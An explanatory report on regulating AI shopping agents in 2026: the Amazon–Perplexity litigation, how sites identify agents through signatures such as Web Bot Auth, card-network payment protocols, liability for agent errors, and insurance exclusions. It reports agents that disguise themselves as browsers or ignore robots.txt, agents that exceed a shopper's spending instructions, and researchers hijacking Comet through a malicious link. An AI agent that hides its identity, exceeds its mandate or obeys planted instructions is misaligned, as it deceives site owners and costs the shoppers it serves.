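Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. In its letter, Amazon had complained, for instance, that Comet didn't give customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

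The judges' argument is stronger on the wording of the Act than on who does the shopping. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout, but Safari doesn't choose what the customer buys. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In comments under the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalled a 2007 case that is hard to reconcile with the decision, in which Ticketmaster won against a company called RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying tickets and passed their requests through its own internet addresses. If only the user of a tool counts as visiting a website, Ticketmaster perhaps should have pursued the brokers instead.

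In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judges ruled on two statutes and one product, and only on whether Amazon was likely to win. Rijo (2026), in PPC Land's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, drew the much broader conclusion that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

| Question | Position after August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Does a developer "access" a site if its own servers contact the site? | Open |
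| Does it do so if it controls the agent more closely than Perplexity did? | Open |
| Can a site enforce its terms of use against agents? | The judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with users |
| Can a site sue for trespass or another civil wrong? | Open |
| Did Perplexity lack authorization, and did Amazon lose at least $5,000, as the CFAA requires? | Not decided |

The first question matters because many agents don't run on the user's computer. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that ChatGPT's agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. If two agents bought the same coat for the same shopper, one running on the shopper's computer and the other on a computer its developer provides, only the second agent's developer might risk breaking the anti-hacking law. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to prefer agents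 that run on the shopper's machine, which are also the hardest for a website to recognise.

Wu would instead ask whether the agent was acting for the user or for its developer. A developer whose agent did what the user asked would share the user's permission to enter. The developer would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data that the purchase didn't require. This test would treat both agents alike. But a website can't see what the user asked for, so it might have to sue to find out whether the agent went beyond that. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests that reach its servers, and that a lawsuit could reveal the rest.

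### Amazon turns to contract law

In its petition for a rehearing by the Ninth Circuit, Amazon wrote that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of AI agents, according to MLex (2026). The court denied the petition on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Amazon returned to the trial court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that server evidence contradicted. The judges had limited their ruling to the evidence then before them, so new evidence about how Comet works could change the result.

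LinkedIn has already used contract law successfully against an automated visitor. Its dispute with hiQ ended with a $500,000 judgment and the ban on scraping, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. For a similar claim, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted its terms. The accounts Perplexity managed in 2024 might help show this, though they belonged to an earlier service.

Amazon had already blocked a second agent by then. Over the weekend before the new complaint, people who sent Meta's assistant, Muse, to shop on Amazon began seeing a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the Conditions of Use. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta said Muse could use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon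 planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

### How a website recognises an agent

A shop has several kinds of evidence about who is visiting.

| Evidence | What the shop checks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared name | The user-agent string | Any program can send any name |
| Network address | Whether the request comes from an address the developer has published | An agent on the shopper's computer uses the shopper's address |
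| Behaviour | How fast the visitor clicks and types, for example | Some real customers look like bots |
| Signature | Whether the request carries a valid cryptographic signature | An agent that wants to hide won't sign |

Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted Web Bot Auth, the main proposal for signatures. It uses public-key cryptography, in which a developer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Suppose a developer's agent requests a shop's raincoat page at noon. With Ed25519, a common signature method, the process works as follows.

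1. The developer picks a secret number *a*, the private key. It computes the public key *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a fixed point on a curve that everybody knows. No publicly known method can work back from *A* to *a* in a useful time.
2. The developer publishes *A* in a file at a standard place on its own website.
3. The agent writes a short message *m* that gives the shop's domain, the developer's domain, the key it is using and a period of validity, say from 12:00 to 12:01.
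4. The agent's software generates a one-time number *r* and computes *R* = *rB*. It then scrambles *R*, *A* and *m* into a single number *h*, which would change completely if anyone altered a letter of *m*. It computes *S* = *r* + *ha* and sends *R* and *S* with the request as the signature.
5. The shop fetches *A* from the developer's website, works out *h* for itself and checks that *SB* = *R* + *hA*.

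The two sides match for a genuine request because *SB* = (*r* + *ha*)*B* = *rB* + *h*(*aB*) = *R* + *hA*. (The real calculation also keeps *S* within a fixed range.) Someone who doesn't know *a* has no practical way to produce an *S* that passes. The shop also checks the time and its own domain, so another site can't save the signed request and reuse it there later.

A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's private key signed a request to that shop within the last minute. It doesn't identify the shopper, or show that the shopper wanted this coat or that the developer will pay for a mistake. If the agent signs only the details in step 3, the signature doesn't protect the page address or the contents of the order form. A fraudster can also buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, so the shop still needs a list of developers it trusts.

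Signing is easier for agents that run on the developer's servers. If a developer put the same private key in browsers on a million laptops, somebody would soon copy it. The developer could give each browser a separate key or sign every request on its own servers, but both take more work.

Some large companies have adopted the method. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Visa built its protocol for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth. Amazon's cloud business lets its customers' agents sign their requests to other people's websites.

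### Cloudflare keeps the list

A small shop is unlikely to check signatures or keep a list of trusted developers itself. Cloudflare does both for the sites on its network. Site owners can admit the agents Cloudflare classes as "signed agents" and block other automated visitors. Akamai, another large network company, and the security firm HUMAN also recognise Web Bot Auth signatures.

Cloudflare sets the policy for site owners who never change its default settings. In July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers by default on new domains, more than a year before its default block on agents on pages with adverts. These defaults give Cloudflare something like the influence of the highway officials who drafted sign standards for others to adopt, though those officials worked for states and Cloudflare has products to sell. One of its services lets sites charge AI crawlers for access, so it could earn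 money from visitors that its own defaults turn away.

Hosting companies can also set terms. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business investigated Perplexity, one of its customers, over reports that it ignored robots.txt, according to heise online's *Perplexity violates AWS guidelines*. A host can stop a crawler from visiting any website by switching off the computers it runs on. It has less power over an agent in the shopper's own browser, although Comet would still need servers to analyse its screenshots.

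### How often automated visitors ignore the rules

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial reason to publicise the problem, and it can count only the bots it recognises. Some of the increase may also reflect a disagreement about what the file covers. The 2022 standard left open whether robots.txt applies when a program opens a page because a user has just asked for it, and Google and OpenAI both take the position that it need not.

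In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites, told all robots to stay away and then asked Perplexity's search engine about them. The answers contained details from the forbidden pages. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million requests a day under its own name and another 3 to 6 million disguised as an ordinary browser. If those figures are right, Perplexity disguised between 11% and 23% of its requests. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's and that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling. The test is good evidence that the pages reached Perplexity somehow, but the estimate of disguised traffic depends on whether Cloudflare correctly identified which requests were Perplexity's.

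None of these figures measures how often AI agents break a shop's terms. A shop can count the agents it catches, but not the ones it mistakes for human customers.

Sites that block agents which identify themselves also give agents a reason to hide. Suppose shops admit half of the agents that identify themselves and catch a fifth of those that don't. A hidden agent then gets in 80% of the time, compared with 50% for one that identifies itself. If shops admitted 90% of the agents that identify themselves, agents would do better to identify themselves even without a penalty for hiding. British motorists made a similar calculation in 1903, when they offered to carry number plates in the hope of escaping the speed limit.

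### What platforms ask of agents

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, while other marketplaces focus on restricting purchases. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned agents that place orders without human review unless eBay has given permission. In 1999 eBay had been willing to let Bidder's Edge search its site at a user's request, but searching didn't commit anyone to pay. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, posted a similar notice in 2025 against agents that complete a payment without a final human review. It has since launched "Agentic Storefronts", which lets agents find products and check out on Shopify's terms.

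A review step protects both shoppers and sellers, because a person who checks the basket may notice that a coat is the wrong size. It also makes disputes easier to settle. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a program form a contract without human review, so on this point the platforms' rule is stricter than the legislatures'.

Amazon can make a reasonable case for controlling agents. An agent logged in to a customer's account can reach the customer's address, order history and saved cards. Amazon's letter to Perplexity cited security researchers who had used a single malicious link to hijack Comet and steal data. If Amazon can't tell the agent from the customer, it can't ask for extra confirmation before a large order or warn customers about an agent with a known flaw. The danger is plausible, although the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon had offered little evidence of it in its own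 store. It is a better reason to make agents identify themselves than to refuse them all.

Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison works if the agent belongs to Perplexity, because a delivery app is a business with its own customers and a restaurant can choose its business partners. If the agent is the user's own tool, like a browser, Amazon is telling its customers which software they may shop with. The Assistant resembles both, since the user starts each task but Perplexity's servers control the clicks.

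Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Perplexity told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the adverts. An agent that compares prices fairly would ignore sponsored listings and might buy from another shop. PYMNTS adds that Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents. Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. Amazon says it is open to working with outside agents, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability*, but a rival that needs Amazon's consent has little bargaining power.

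Civil liberties groups saw a wider risk in Amazon's use of the CFAA. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Perplexity, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), jointly with the browser maker Mozilla and others. After the ruling, EFF wrote that the judges had correctly understood that users operate the tool. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, which suggests that many businesses expected the outcome to affect them.

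Goldman doubts that contracts are a complete answer. If every website wrote its own terms for agents, people could get into legal trouble through ordinary browsing unless they first checked each site's rules. Drivers who crossed American city limits in the 1920s had the same complaint. But Goldman also sees why the law might support an owner who has clearly refused access, since sites need that power to defend against real attacks.

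Amazon's terms allow the simpler remedy of closing the account of any customer who sends in a forbidden agent. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had done this to anyone who used the Assistant. Closing accounts would cost Amazon sales, which may be why it prefers to pursue the developer.

### Who can exclude agents, and who answers for it

The four tests give different results for a large shop, a small one and a network company.

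| Test | Amazon | A small shop | Cloudflare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it exclude agents? | From its own shop, when it recognises them | Mostly with a network company's help | From the many sites that keep its settings |
| Can it see what they do? | Clicks and orders, but not the user's instructions | Its own visitor records | Patterns across many sites, but little of what follows a purchase |
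| Does it bear the loss? | Returns, lost adverts and some fraud | The same, with less money to absorb them | Very little |
| Does it answer to those harmed? | Customers can shop elsewhere | Customers can shop elsewhere | Site owners can leave, but shoppers aren't its customers |

Websites bear enough of the loss from bad agents to want to restrict them, but they also lose money when a good agent finds a shopper a lower price. Their rules will therefore tend to restrict both. A shop in a crowded market risks losing customers to competitors if it blocks their agents. Amazon faces less of this risk because it holds many customers' order histories, saved cards and delivery subscriptions.

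Cloudflare loses little when an agent orders the wrong item, so its default settings mostly reflect what site owners want. When Amazon shut Perplexity out, the company could hire lawyers and appeal, but a shopper with poor eyesight who relies on an agent to read product pages may get only an error message and not know whether the shop or its network company refused the request.

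## Payment networks set terms for AI agents that buy, 2025 to 2026

An agent that gets past a shop's defences still has to pay for the raincoat. If it pays by card, the purchase goes through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which can refuse an agent at every shop that takes its cards. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a new framework for purchases by agents on 18 April 2026. Banks that issue Visa cards or handle Visa payments have to follow the network's rules, although no legislature voted on the framework.

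### How a card network binds banks and shops

A card purchase usually involves two banks. The issuer gives the shopper the card, and the acquirer handles card payments for the shop. When the shopper pays, the shop's request goes through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer, which approves or declines it.

The network's contracts are with the banks. Visa publishes its rules for "our financial institution clients" and refers shops to their own agreement with the acquirer. The rules bind shops because the network requires the acquirer to include them in that agreement. Mastercard's rulebook (2026) has sections on the terms that merchant agreements must contain, on audits, on penalties for noncompliance and on ending a bank's participation. Acquirers also have their own reason to monitor shops, since Visa holds them responsible for the losses their shops incur.

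Banks receive changes, many of them very small, as dated instructions. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of coming changes from the card-technology company Marqeta, includes a new layout for one field in American Express cash-machine messages, mandatory worldwide from 16 October 2026.

Shops risk penalties if too many customers dispute their purchases. In the United States, Visa generally flags a shop when fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online and other remote card transactions and number at least 1,500 a month, according to Chargeflow's guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Chargeflow fights chargebacks, which are reversals of disputed card payments, on behalf of shops.

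Suppose a shop has 100,000 such orders a month and 1,400 disputes, a rate of 1.4%. It then accepts 5,000 orders from agents, and shoppers dispute 250 of them. The shop now has 1,650 disputes in 105,000 orders, or 1.57%, which is above the threshold. A few hundred misunderstood instructions could therefore put the shop at risk of fees and of losing card payments, though neither is automatic.

### The chip-card deadline of October 2015

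The networks had already shown that they could change behaviour by moving losses from one business to another. Criminals could copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a simple copy doesn't work. But American shops had little reason to buy chip readers, because the issuer usually bore the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. Issuers had little reason to pay for chip cards that few shops could read.

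On 1 October 2015 the main networks changed who paid for counterfeit cards used in most American shops.

| | Card has a chip | Card has only a stripe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop can read chips | Issuer pays, as before | Issuer pays, as before |
| Shop can read only stripes | Shop pays, through its acquirer | Issuer pays, as before |

Only one of the four cases changed overnight. No law required chips, and a shop could keep its old terminal if it accepted the risk. The networks eventually moved the deadline for petrol stations to 2021 because replacing pumps was expensive.

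Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had adopted chips. This figure leaves out shops that had not, and fraud that moved elsewhere. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total rose. Online shopping was growing anyway, but some criminals had probably switched to remote purchases, where a chip made no difference.

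The deadline also hurt some shops that had tried to meet it. A Florida grocery company sued the networks in 2016, saying it had bought chip readers but was still waiting for approval to switch them on. Meanwhile, it had to pay for charges on counterfeit cards that it would not have been liable for before.

### What the agent, the shopper and the shop sign

Purchases by AI agents don't fit the card networks' existing categories. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that networks separate purchases the cardholder makes in the moment from those a shop makes later under a prior agreement, such as a subscription. If an agent waits two weeks for a price to drop, its purchase fits neither category, since the shopper is absent and may never have dealt with the shop. The bank's security software may also detect that nobody is typing and send a passcode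 to the shopper's phone, which the agent can't read.

Visa's answer is the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. Visa (2025) named Microsoft, Shopify, Stripe and Coinbase among the companies that gave early feedback. The agent signs its requests to the shop in much the same way as in Web Bot Auth. The signed information has three parts:

1. The first part shows that Visa has approved the agent and that the agent wants to look at or buy a product.
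2. The second tells the shop whether the shopper already has an account there.
3. The third ties the request to particular payment details.

The signature doesn't show that the shopper wanted a raincoat, so Visa checks that separately. Its Intelligent Commerce service records the shopper's instructions and compares them with the agent's request for payment details. According to Visa, it then compares that request with what the shop tries to charge. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100.

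Mastercard's Agent Pay admits only registered agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the real card number. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a record that links the shopper's identity and instructions to what the agent did. Each party can see only the parts of the record it needs. In September 2026 Mastercard added a virtual card for agents, which cardholders can restrict by amount or retailer.

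Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, goes furthest in recording what the shopper wanted. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements that other parties can check. In the first version, published in September 2025, the purchase of a raincoat would work roughly like this:

1. The shopper signs an intent mandate on their own device, such as "one grey raincoat, size medium, up to $120, by Friday".
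2. The shop signs a cart with the exact coat and price, which commits it to the offer.
3. If the shopper is present, they sign the cart as well. If not, the agent relies on the intent mandate.
4. A separate payment mandate tells the network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present.

The signatures make it hard for a malicious web page to change the order unnoticed before it reaches the shop, but they don't help much if the original instruction was vague.

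OpenAI and the payment company Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets ChatGPT pass an order to a shop. Stripe issues a payment token that works only for one shop and one cart total, so the AI model never handles the card number. The token limits the damage an agent can do by mistake, but it isn't a signed record of what the shopper asked for.

| Scheme | Designers | What the shop can check | What the bank or network can see |
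| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | That Visa approved the agent | The charge, and the shopper's instructions if Visa holds them |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard, with Google for Verifiable Intent | That the agent is registered, and parts of the signed record | The token and parts of the signed record |
| AP2 | Google, which gave it to an industry standards body in April 2026 | The limits the shopper signed | That an agent took part, and whether the shopper was present |
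| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | That the token covers this cart | The card, the shop and the amount |

AI developers therefore wrote or helped write several of these schemes. Google also developed a wider shopping protocol with Shopify and others, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft joined its technical council in 2026. Their role resembles that of the motor clubs that supplied the draftsman for the Uniform Vehicle Code. The networks still decide whether an agent can use a card, but developers strongly influence what evidence the agent leaves.

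### Who pays for a second coat

The limits described above might not stop an agent from buying two $120 raincoats when an American shopper asked for one. A token for a single $120 cart would block a $240 order, but the agent could request a second token. Software that checks each order against a $120 limit, without counting the orders, would allow two separate $120 orders.

The shop sends both coats, as the agent ordered. If the shop accepts returns, the shopper has only the postage and trouble of sending one back. If the sale is final, who bears the extra $120 depends on how the agent paid.

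If the shopper paid by credit card, they could argue that the second purchase was unauthorised. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, a purchase is unauthorised if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority exists when the shopper's conduct gives others good reason to think the agent may buy. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, concludes that this test arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The shopper has also received a second coat, which looks like a benefit unless they send it back. If the argument succeeded, the shopper would owe at most $50.

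Section 4.1.23.10 of Visa's rules, in the edition of 24 October 2026, makes cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted by TinyFish). A private rule can't remove a right that federal law gives cardholders. But no court has decided how that law applies to AI agents, and banks will probably follow Visa's rule until one does.

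The shopper has a better argument under another part of Regulation Z, which covers goods the buyer did not accept or the shop did not deliver as agreed. Refusing the second parcel would support this claim. If the issuer agrees, it credits the shopper and usually recovers the $120 from the shop through a chargeback, even though the shop did nothing wrong. Goodwin expects some shoppers to make this claim when they just dislike what the agent chose. A signed order for two coats would help the shop defend itself.

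A debit card gives the shopper less protection. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, treats a payment as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual authority. Under the official interpretation, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative is liable for everything the relative spends, even beyond what they agreed, until the cardholder tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's payments. Regulators have not said whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If it does, the shopper pays for the second coat. Regulation E also has no equivalent of the "not accepted" claim, so the shopper would have to rely on the network's own dispute rules.

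Shoppers have the least protection when an agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. With x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website requests payment, the agent signs a transfer and the money moves at once. FBT Gibbons points out that no bank can reverse the payment through a chargeback. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze funds, but it usually does so only when a court or the police ask, and they are unlikely to intervene over a purchase as small as a raincoat.

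| Payment method | Shopper's best chance of a refund | Who probably bears the extra $120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card | A claim that they did not accept the second coat | The shop if the claim succeeds, otherwise the shopper |
| Debit card | The network's dispute rules | The shopper, though the law is untested |
| Stablecoin | The shop's goodwill | The shopper |

The last column omits the agent's provider, although the provider made the mistake. Visa requires providers to follow only the criteria the cardholder set, so a provider whose agent buys two coats has broken the rules. Visa can disqualify the provider, but that doesn't refund the shopper, who would need a separate claim for breach of contract. Goodwin considers the law on such claims unsettled. The instruction to buy one coat is at least clear, but Goodwin gives a harder example of an agent that books a flight on the right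 route and within budget, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

American Express has promised to protect its cardholders when registered agents make purchases for them. Reshmi Suresh, who runs agent payments at the payment company Worldpay, notes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the promise doesn't settle what the shop loses. If an agent isn't registered with any network and enters a saved card number, these rules and promises may not apply.

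### Few purchases so far, and no separate count of disputes

By December 2025, Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases in controlled pilots. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from ordinary merchant websites in Europe. More than 30 card issuers took part, but TinyFish lists only four merchants. On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for some of its highest-paying American subscribers. These subscribers have to approve each payment with a check such as Face ID, which gives them a chance to notice a duplicate order.

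Surveys differ on how many people want more than this. Worldpay found that 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey for another payment company, ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant make purchases that met conditions they had set without asking for their approval. The ACI question was stricter because it ruled out a final check. Most shoppers may be happy for an agent to fill in the forms as long as they can still approve the purchase themselves.

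TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* points out that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides have a separate dispute code for agents. A bank has to file a complaint about the second coat under a code meant for human purchases, so the networks can't find out how often agents exceed their instructions just by counting codes.

### The argument over who should pay

At the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, bankers and lawyers discussed who should bear the loss when AI agents exceed their instructions. A New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Visa's rules had made cardholders responsible since April.

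The case for making providers pay is that they can do the most to prevent the mistake. A shopper can set a spending limit but can't see how the software will apply it. Suppose an agent duplicates a $120 purchase once in every 1,000 orders. The expected loss is 12 cents an order. A check that costs 3 cents an order and catches two-thirds of the duplicates would prevent 8 cents of that loss, so it is worth having. But a provider that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to add the check unless it fears losing customers.

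Suresh warns of shoppers who falsely claim that their agent disobeyed them, and providers can reasonably object that paying every such claim would attract more false ones. A provider that had to pay them all would probably also ask shoppers to confirm every detail, which Goodwin notes would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. As a compromise, the provider could pay when the agent breaks a recorded limit, and the shopper could accept poor choices within it. The provider would then pay for the second coat but perhaps not for the impractical flight.

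That compromise needs a reliable record, which AP2 and Verifiable Intent could supply, but someone would still have to decide who pays. Sataua reports that when Fortune asked who would be responsible for a mistaken purchase, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

Officials disagree about whether the law needs to change. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was too early for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies had left agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to act.

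The European Commission proposed a law on 11 November that would let shoppers choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every purchase, some purchases or none. Shoppers would keep their consumer rights in every case. European buyers can already return most online purchases within 14 days, so an agent's unwanted purchase would often cost them no more than the return postage.

### Objections to rule by payment network

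Shops and smaller payment companies have reason to worry about the networks' market power. Visa handled $6.985 trillion of US transactions, according to eMarketer's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. Few shops could realistically refuse its cards over its rules for agents. Phil Bruno, an executive at ACI Worldwide, called the networks' plans a "land grab for infrastructure standards". The US Department of Justice sued Visa in 2024, accusing it of illegally protecting a monopoly in debit payments, which Visa denies.

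AI developers could also become gatekeepers. OpenAI's Instant Checkout charged shops 4% of each sale, or $4.80 on a $120 coat, and Fortune (2026) reports that shops found this too expensive. Competition between networks, developers and payment companies may keep such fees down, but it helps shoppers less if every network makes them responsible for the agent's mistakes.

Networks can also block lawful sales. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the Steam game shop, removed some adult games after payment companies objected. Valve said the companies had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Mastercard replied that it allowed all lawful purchases and had not demanded the removal. Whichever account is right, a seller can lose access to a market without any court finding that it broke the law. If agents can pay only through approved channels, a network that objects to a product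 could make it hard for them to buy it anywhere.

Many harmful actions involve no payment, so a card network can't block them. For example, an agent could attack another company's computers or make a thousand free restaurant reservations. A card network can help only if someone requires a payment for the action, as Los Angeles did when it introduced deposits for tee times.

Hadfield and colleagues discuss limiting the kinds of transaction that agents may make and creating procedures to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents, so that an agent can't accumulate money faster than regulators can react. They warn that an agent shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrency, where it may not have to identify itself and nobody can easily reverse a payment.

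Agents that follow their instructions might also switch from cards to stablecoins. A shop doesn't have to worry about chargebacks on stablecoin payments, so it might offer agents a lower price for paying that way. A shopper's agent, told to find the cheapest coat, could accept the discount and give up the shopper's right to dispute the purchase. Visa has been working with Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402, but a compatible signature would not by itself add a right to a refund.

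### How payment networks fare on the four tests

A payment network has more power to exclude agents than a single shop or city. Visa can disqualify a provider, cutting off its access to Visa's agent payments at every shop. The provider could still use another network or a stablecoin, and a browser agent that fills in an ordinary card form may be mistaken for its owner.

Networks see the amount, shop and time of a purchase, and can compare them across millions of shops, but they generally don't see the items bought. An ordinary $240 charge looks the same whether the shopper wanted two coats or one expensive one, so a network needs the signed instructions to tell the difference. Those instructions could reveal a great deal about the shopper, which is a good reason to show each party only part of them.

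The networks bear little of the direct loss, which their rules divide among issuers, acquirers, shops and cardholders. But the networks have a strong interest in public trust, because people who fear that an agent will empty their account won't give it a card. A network therefore has good reason to stop fraud that would make headlines, but less reason to worry about who loses $120 when an agent buys an unwanted coat.

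The networks are weakest on accountability. Banks are their customers and can bargain with them, while shoppers and small shops mostly have to accept what they agree. A shopper who disagreed with Visa's rule on responsibility could complain to their bank, but the bank has to follow that rule. EMVCo, the standards body owned by the major card networks, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of the month.

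## Insurers price, exclude and certify AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Card networks help decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong item, but an agent can also leak customer records, libel a competitor or break into another company's computers. A business sued over such an act will usually turn to its insurer. In January 2026, American insurers gained standard policy wording that lets them refuse some of these claims. Meanwhile, a few specialist companies were starting to sell cover for agents that had passed their tests.

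### Policies that don't mention AI

Insurers wrote most business policies before companies used AI agents, so the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude damage by agents. The trade calls this "silent" cover. Rosanes reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from ordinary policies (*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). In that case, insurers have collected no premium for the risk, and a business may not know whether its policy covers an agent until it makes a claim.

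The estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in persuading businesses that their existing insurance isn't enough. The co-authors include insurers, brokers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The report also compares two surveys. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two measures don't quite match, because a company could manage its risks adequately without calling its methods mature.

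### Three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts policy wording that insurers across the United States use. In July 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. From January 2026, insurers could add these exclusions to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injuries, damaged property and certain other wrongs, such as defamation.

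The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, the category that includes defamation. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and finished work, which a builder relies on if a wall falls down after the job.

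All three forms are optional. An insurer that attaches the broadest one may be able to refuse a claim even if AI did little of the work. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply.

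It is hard to tell how many insurers use the forms. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April 2026 to use them or their own equivalents. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. But each record covers only one of those 50 places, so the total could represent as few as 82 nationwide filings, and one insurer could have made several of them. The count also covers filings, not policies, so it does not establish the headline claim of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

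Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lam argued that without exclusions, an insurer might refuse a customer altogether over a risk it doesn't understand. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

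### Why these forms matter less for financial losses

Most harm from software agents is likely to be financial, and general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses anyway. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the type of claim usually determines which policy applies. The table applies that principle to five agents.

| What the agent does | Policy most likely to apply | Effect of the ISO forms |
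| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives bad safety advice, and a visitor is hurt | General liability | CG 40 47 removes the cover |
| Publishes a false accusation about a competitor | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 removes the cover |
| Exposes customers' data | Cyber | None |
| Makes an error that costs a client money | Technology errors and omissions | None |
| Rejects job applicants unfairly | Employment practices | None |

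The solar installer Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. An AI exclusion could leave a smaller company uninsured against a similar claim. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. Because that loss was financial, an ordinary general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered it even without an AI exclusion.

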